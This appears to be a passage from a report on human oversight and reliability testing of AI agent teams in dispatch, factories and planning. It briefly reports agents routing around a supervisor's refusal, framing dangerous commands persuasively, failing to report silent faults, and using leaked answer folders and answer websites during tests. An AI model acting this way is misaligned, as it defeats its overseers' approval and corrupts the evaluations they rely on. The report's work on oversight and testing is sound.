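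In the earlier dispatch calculation, the agents had to hand over a call after 30 seconds to meet the 60-second limit. If the dispatcher also needs those 20 seconds to understand the call, the agents have to hand it over after 10 seconds, which leaves them little time to be useful. It is safer for a dispatcher to follow every emergency call from the start while the agents prepare a proposal.

Time is less of a problem in most factories and planning offices, but a planner has more to absorb. Someone who takes over a half-finished city plan needs the assumptions and rejected options as well as the current map.

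### When approval takes 80 minutes of every hour

Suppose an agent team sends 40 requests an hour and a careful review takes two minutes. One person can review 30 an hour, so the queue would grow by ten every hour. With two approvers, requests would still wait about a minute and a half on average if they arrive at random and vary widely in difficulty. That delay could be acceptable in a factory, but in dispatch the average wait alone would exceed the 60-second limit.

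People under pressure tend to review faster instead of letting the queue grow. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when time was short. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review played a part in 105 of 290 reported failures. In 80 of these, automatic approval had let the agent's actions through. Some users switch it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

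Hossain and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of an approver's workload and errors. An approver who sees only a short description takes 16 seconds per request, so 40 requests an hour would take 11 minutes. If two of the 40 were unsafe, about one would get through each hour. With the best screen, the work would take 22 minutes and about one unsafe request would get through every two hours, but the approver would also refuse about five legitimate requests an hour instead of three.

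The better solution is to send people fewer requests. Suppose fixed rules can settle 20 of the 40, such as moving a plate to a free belt. Another 12 belong to three orders, and the approver reviews each order as a single plan in four minutes. The other eight still need two minutes each. The total is now:

3 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 28 minutes

The approver should see these eight requests in order of possible harm and time remaining, not in order of arrival. A language model can help rank them, but ordinary rules should set a minimum rank for certain actions so the model can't put an ambulance diversion at the bottom of the list. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found no product in use that screened requests by risk, although this was the only method said to offer both security and few interruptions. A buyer would therefore have to test such screening thoroughly.

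An agent can give a calm explanation for a dangerous command when it asks for approval, so *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the surrounding software show its own warning first. Four of the five systems tested in the paper waited indefinitely for an answer, which would be unacceptable in dispatch. Agents may also look for another way to do something after a refusal. If a supervisor refuses an agent's request to close a street, the refusal should cover every way of closing it, not only the command on the screen.

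### Three forms of authority

A person can approve each action, approve a plan with limits, or supervise by exception, stepping in only when something unusual happens. Most services will need all three for different decisions.

| Form of authority | Emergency response | Manufacturing | Urban planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Sending or diverting an ambulance | Any command outside the approved limits | Adopting a plan, issuing a permit |
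| Approve a plan with limits | A drone search of a marked area until a set time | A production program for a family of products | A set of studies with agreed data and assumptions |
| Supervise by exception | Transcription, routine non-emergency calls | Choosing between two belts | Small changes to traffic-signal timing |

**Approving each action** suits decisions that are hard to reverse and few enough to review properly. Ambulance assignments are numerous, but a control room has many dispatchers. If each of London's three calls a minute led to one approval request and each review took 33 seconds, the reviews would take about 100 minutes of staff time an hour. A room of dispatchers who already know the calls could handle that, but one supervisor could not. A council makes only a few binding planning decisions a year, so there is no good reason to delegate them to agents.

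**Approving a plan with limits** reduces interruptions and lets the approver see how the actions fit together. The limits have to be specific. For a drone search, they could be the area, maximum height, distance from people and return time. The agents can change the route within those limits, but they must ask again before crossing any of them.

People can easily approve a faulty plan if it looks plausible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as payments and travel bookings. Many trusted plans that contained faults. People who could edit the plans improved one faulty plan but made some good ones worse. On the three tasks where the agent's plan was perfect, their edits lowered the average plan quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 out of 5. A factory or emergency service should therefore repeat its formal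 checks after any human edit.

Approving the plan was also not enough when the agent carried it out badly. In one travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary. Letting people step in during execution raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. Taking part in both planning and execution increased people's mental workload, so a service should reserve that involvement for the steps where a wrong choice would do the most harm.

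**Supervision by exception** needs the fewest people, so it appeals to services that are short of staff. Ramos suggests that AI could handle routine work while dispatchers supervise and step in for complex or high-risk calls. But this works only if the software recognises the exceptions, and Rathnayake's review *Toward Collaborative AI* (2026) finds that current agents often struggle to determine when to pause or involve a person.

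Silent faults make this worse. In the tool-fault trials described earlier, agents treated only 58.8% of plausible but wrong values as a problem. If agents in service did no better, they would not report the other 41% to their supervisor. Sensors and fixed rules should therefore provide most of the triggers, such as an unconfirmed ambulance position or an oven temperature near its limit.

A supervisor should also review a random sample of the decisions that raised no alarm. If the agents make 20 delegated decisions an hour, checking two of them takes about four minutes. Over 100 hours, the supervisor would check 200 decisions. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one wrong decision. Sampling is too slow to protect an individual patient, but it can show that a delegated task needs closer supervision.

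### Who answers for a joint decision

Approval becomes harder when several agencies own the agents. In an evacuation of a riverside estate where only Hill Lane stays dry, the road department's agent might propose using both lanes for cars leaving the estate, while the fire service's agent proposes bringing pumps in by the same road. Each request is sensible on its own, so each agency's supervisor could approve one without anyone approving the joint plan, and the fire engines would meet the evacuation traffic head-on.

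Merritt and colleagues list unclear responsibility for "who approved what" as a danger of running several robots as one system. The solution is to name one person who sees the whole joint plan and can reject it. Under the Incident Command System, agency leaders who share command can appoint a single operations chief, who could approve the joint plan. Each agency should keep the right to withdraw its own crews from danger, but a withdrawal must reopen the plan because other agencies may depend on those crews.

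Liability law differs between countries, so the agencies should settle their responsibilities to one another in a written agreement before they connect their agents. It could divide them as follows:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| An agent supplied false or outdated information | The agency that operates the agent, which can then hold its supplier to the contract |
| Approved parts of the plan conflicted | The person who approved the joint plan |
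| An agency changed its part without telling the others | That agency |
| Nobody had authority over the joint plan | The leaders who connected the agents |

It is fair to hold an approver responsible only if that person had the relevant information, enough time to assess it and real power to refuse. An operations chief who has ten seconds to approve a plan for 50 vehicles has none of these in practice. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they could barely control. If records show that approvers regularly had too little time, agency leaders should answer for the result and reduce the number of approval requests.

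The same principle applies within one organisation. A factory may run a scheduling agent from one supplier and a robot agent from another, but the shift supervisor can't answer for a conflict between them without being able to see what both are doing. In city planning, several departments may supply agents, but the council or official who adopts the plan should answer for the choice, while the departments remain responsible for the accuracy of their data. At each change of shift, whoever is in charge should formally hand over open requests, current limits and unresolved conflicts, so that one named person always knows that the decision is theirs.

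## Testing the team and judging whether the evidence is enough

Whoever is responsible for a team's decisions needs to know how often the team fails, and a short trial gives little information about that. In the simulated hexagonal factory, the researchers ran each task ten times, and some team structures succeeded every time. Ten successes in ten runs show only that the true success rate is above about 74%, with 95% confidence.

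### What a clean run proves

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten trials, p is 0.26, which leaves a success rate of 74%. When n is large, the formula becomes simpler. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Therefore:

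p ≈ 3 ÷ n

It takes about 3,000 clean trials to show that a team fails less than once in a thousand. Every failure during the test raises the number:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

A team that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has only a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need to fail only once in about 28,500. But if the supplier may repeat the test, a team that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The contract should therefore fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, and count every attempt.

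For equipment that runs continuously, testing is measured in operating hours instead of trials. Showing that dangerous failures occur no more than once per million hours takes about three million hours without one, or 342 years on one installation. Showing that the robot cell described earlier meets its limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour would take about 1,370 years.

### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

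*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) examines a target typical of aircraft control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

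Butler and Finelli then considered two shortcuts. One is to track how a program improves as engineers remove bugs, then extend the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend to the aircraft target would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to run several versions and multiply their failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, any given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours. But if joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely reveal none, and the engineers would believe the system to be hundreds of times safer than it is. Agent teams are prone to this error because language models share many of their mistakes.

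Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. If the tester starts with no firm opinion, and the system runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another s hours is roughly:

t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. To be 99.9% sure of the next 1,000, the tester would need 999,000 failure-free hours, or 114 years. Anyone who claims more confidence must have other grounds, such as a very simple design or a mathematical proof. In a separate paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

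According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but another part of the standard states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

A buyer can still show a failure rate of one in a thousand, but a rate of one in a million hours has to come from something engineers can analyse. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is practical only when few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. Unlike a relay and a light curtain, seven agents exchanging messages in ordinary language do not meet those conditions.

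### What weakens the figures for agent teams

The formula assumes independent trials, and agent tests often break that assumption. Suppose a supplier replays 100 past incidents 30 times each and reports 3,000 clean trials. If the team handles an incident well once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add little. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same incident, the 3,000 trials are worth about:

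3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194 independent trials

The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1.5%, not 0.1%. Testing thousands of different incidents gives much better evidence than repeating a few incidents many times.

Simulators leave out some real situations, so tests that use them can miss failures. Suppose one in 500 real calls comes from someone who gives an old street name, the simulator never includes such a call, and the team gets half of them wrong. That adds one failure per 1,000 real calls, and a million simulated calls would not reveal it.

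Short tests can also miss failures that build up over a shift. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history. Newer models probably do better, but testers should still run a dispatch team through a full simulated shift without restarting it.

Test material can also leak to the agents. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website of test results, describes three leaks its researchers found in their own tests. The agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, file names revealed which test they were taking, and some agents went straight to websites that listed the answers. A centre that replays old calls should remove the crew's closing notes and anything else that would reveal how the incident ended.

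### Measuring more than success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions with 12 measures, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The Princeton tracker presents the paper's results. All scores run from 0 to 1.

**Consistency** measures whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources. The score for outcomes is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures, because the outcome is the same every time. Four successes in five runs score 0.36.

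**Robustness** compares the success rate under changed conditions with the normal one. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

**Predictability** is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The agent rated its confidence after each task, and the score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that rating and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

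**Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm that could do:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score but keep safety separate, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

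The tests covered 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and 165 research tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files. The table takes the results for Google from Princeton's *Provider* page and those for GPT-5.5 from its *Agent* page. The first figure in each cell is for the airline tasks and the second is for GAIA.

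| Model | Tasks completed | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% / 62.8% | 0.84 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% / 76.2% | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% / 79.2% | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% / 52.5% | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
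| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% / 46.7% | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 1.00 |

Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the success rate on the airline tasks rose by almost 22 percentage points, but consistency rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. Rabanser and colleagues also found large gains in accuracy but small gains in reliability across the 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

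Predictability seems to have improved much more, but most of that gain could come from accuracy alone. An agent that always claims 90% confidence would score 0.66 if right 59% of the time and 0.84 if right 81% of the time, without being any better at recognising its mistakes. A separate measure, discrimination, is how often the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. A rule such as "send the case to a dispatcher when the agent is unsure" would therefore be almost useless with the first model and unreliable with the second.

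High robustness scores may also overstate how well agents handle faults. The test software triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls but usually recovered before the agent saw anything. Based on the published retry probabilities, only about 2% of calls ended in a fault. About 90% of the faults were visible, such as timeouts and error messages, and agents handle these far better than silent faults, where a tool falsely reports success. A factory should test silent faults separately.

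The safety scores can also be misleading. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives a reassuring safety score of 0.962, but this reflects violations in 6.4% of runs with an average severity of 0.6, so at least one violation must have been in the most severe class. The older GPT-5.2 completed only 60.3% of the tasks but broke rules no more often, in 5.1% of runs, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page.

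That difference is probably due to chance. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but the published percentages for the airline tasks fit three runs per task, or 78 in total. If so, violations occurred in five of the newer model's runs and four of the older model's. Another language model judged what counted as a violation, which adds further error.

The study also tested single agents, not teams, so a buyer has to apply these measures to the whole team and its tools. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, and adds recoverability and governability as dimensions for systems that act on the outside world. A dispatch centre could measure recoverability as the time the team takes to return to a correct record after a fault, and governability as the share of stop commands that take effect.

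### Five stages, each with a condition for stopping

A buyer can limit the harm from an unknown failure rate by giving the team authority gradually. The table shows how this could work for a team that proposes ambulances for low-urgency calls in one district. The numbers are examples. The centre has to define a "dangerous proposal" before starting.

| Stage | What the team does | Condition for moving on | Condition for stopping |
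|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Handles past calls that its developers have never seen | 1,000 different calls without a dangerous proposal | One dangerous proposal |
| Simulation with faults | Runs a simulated district while engineers cause failures | 300 clean trials for each type of fault | A false report of success, or a failed handover to staff |
| Beside staff | Receives live calls, but dispatchers don't see its proposals | 3,000 calls, including busy nights, without a dangerous proposal | One dangerous proposal, or any change to the model |
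| Limited authority | Proposes ambulances during the day, and a dispatcher approves each one | 3,000 more calls, and staff reject enough deliberately planted bad proposals | A dangerous delay caused by a proposal, or a failed fallback drill |
| Wider authority | Works at night and in more districts, and later makes some small choices alone | No final condition, because sampling continues | Any earlier stopping condition, or a steady rise in corrections by staff |

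After a stop, engineers find the cause, and the team returns to replay with fresh calls. Calls that engineers used to fix a fault can show that the fix works, but they no longer count as independent evidence.

Replaying past emergency calls is easy, but it can't show what would have happened after a different decision. If the team replays a call from 2024 and chooses a different ambulance from the one that was sent, nobody knows when it would have arrived. Replay also leaves out the repeat calls people would have made if that ambulance had been late. Such calls did much of the damage when London's ambulance dispatch system failed in 1992.

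Simulation fills some of these gaps, and it lets engineers test rare faults often. Suppose the link to the ambulances fails during 1% of calls. A test of 300 ordinary calls would include about three such failures. If the engineers instead cut the link in all 300 and the team handles every call safely, they can be about 95% confident that it fails on at most 1% of calls with the link down. Because the link is down for only 1% of calls, this fault would then add at most one failure in 10,000 calls. Showing the same with ordinary calls would take about 30,000 of them. The calculation depends on a good estimate of how often the link fails, and it works only for faults on the engineers' list.

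Running the team beside staff exposes it to the real callers, accents and bad phone lines that a simulator lacks. Reviewers should judge the team's proposals and the dispatchers' choices without knowing which is which. At two minutes per call, reviewing 3,000 calls takes 100 hours, so the centre has to budget for it. This stage can't show what happens when the team's choices are carried out, because the ambulances follow the dispatchers' orders. Only the stage with limited authority tests that.

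Factories can use the same stages, with a simulated production line, then real machines running without parts, then one shift a day. A city can replay old plans and compare the agents' flood or traffic forecasts with what happened, but it has no equivalent of 3,000 live calls and will have too few cases to calculate a meaningful failure rate.

### What to repeat after an update

A new model can perform better on average but worse on the cases that matter, so test results for the old version cannot be assumed to apply to the new one. Rabanser and colleagues recommend a formal reliability assessment before any change to the model, its instructions or the surrounding software.

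The centre can reduce review work by running the old and new versions on the same calls. If they disagree on 40 of 1,000, reviewers can concentrate on those 40. Both versions may make the same errors on some of the other 960, but the update has not made those results worse. This comparison can reveal new faults quickly, but it can't replace the 3,000 live calls used to estimate the original failure rate.

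The contract should let the centre keep a fixed version for a stated period and require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. If an urgent security fix has to go in sooner, the team should return to limited authority while the centre repeats the tests. New roads, hospital closures and changes in how people describe emergencies can make old test results unreliable even without an update. Replaying a small sample of recent calls every month would help detect this.

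### An assurance case for low-urgency calls

The main claim of an assurance case for the ambulance team could be that its proposals cause a dangerous delay on no more than one in 10,000 low-urgency calls when a dispatcher approves each proposal. In the table, a "bad proposal" is one that would cause such a delay.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Can current evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
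| Only low-urgency calls reach the team | A call-taker sorts the calls, and fixed rules return any call with warning signs | Yes, after tests with thousands of real emergencies |
| Every proposed ambulance is free and has an open route | An ordinary program checks confirmed records | Yes, if those records are accurate |
| Staff can take over if the agents stop | Regular drills at busy times | Yes |
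| Dispatchers reject at least three in four bad proposals | Planted errors during normal shifts | Possibly, but each centre has to measure it |
| **The agents make a bad proposal that passes the program's check on no more than one in 2,500 calls** | **Live results from this team, with this model** | **No** |
| Updates do not invalidate the other steps | A fixed version, and new tests after each change | Yes, if the supplier agrees |

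The main claim follows from the figures in the fourth and fifth rows. If one call in 2,500 leads to a bad proposal and dispatchers miss one in four of those proposals, one call in 10,000 ends in a dangerous delay.

Showing that the error rate is no higher than one in 2,500 takes 7,500 calls without an error. At 50 low-urgency calls a day, that is 150 days on a single model version. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the centre will never finish the test. Published results don't replace this testing, because they come from other tasks and mostly from simulations.

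Multiplying the rates may also be too optimistic. If an agent confuses Station Road with Station Street, the dispatcher may well do the same, so people could miss more than one in four of the errors that agents actually make.

The centre could make the argument depend less on the weak step. The call-taker could confirm the address with the caller before the agents receive it, and an ordinary program could list the ambulances that would arrive no more than two minutes after the nearest one. The agents would choose only from that list. If the records are correct, their worst choice would delay help by two minutes, which is tolerable for most low-urgency calls. The safety claim would rest mainly on the address check and the program, which are both much easier to test. The agents would also be less useful, and a centre might reasonably decide that a scheduling program alone is enough.

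Al-Refai and colleagues call for graded certification of agents, similar to the certification used in aviation and the car industry. Until such a scheme exists, each buyer has to decide how strong the evidence for each step must be.

### Comparing the team with people

A supplier may reply that these standards are unfair, because nobody asks human dispatchers for 7,500 clean calls. Dispatchers also misread addresses and send the wrong ambulance, and refusing a team of agents that makes fewer mistakes could lead to deaths. This is a good argument, because the agents shouldn't be compared with a perfect service that doesn't exist. Human performance also leaves room for improvement, since software detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did in the Copenhagen trial.

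The comparison needs data that many centres probably don't have. A centre must first measure the error rate of dispatchers working alone, using the same definition of an error and the same blind reviewers as for dispatchers working with the agents. It should then assign calls at random to the two groups. Otherwise, staff may keep the hard calls for themselves, which would make the agents look better than they are.

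The number of calls a trial needs depends on how rare the outcome is. Suppose dispatchers alone choose an unsuitable ambulance for 2% of calls and the agents would halve that. A trial would need about 2,300 calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about three months at 50 calls a day. But if the outcome is a death that happens once in 10,000 calls, the trial would need about 470,000 calls in each group to detect a halving, which would take more than 50 years. A single centre can therefore compare common errors, but it would have to pool its data with many others to compare deaths.

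An agent team and a group of human dispatchers can also perform equally well on average but differ in their worst hours. Forty dispatchers who each make an occasional mistake rarely make the same one on the same night, whereas an agent team that misreads a flood warning may repeat the error on every call from the district until somebody notices. The comparison should therefore include the worst hour as well as the average one, and a centre can collect that evidence only by testing both groups in simulated storms, outages and surges in calls.
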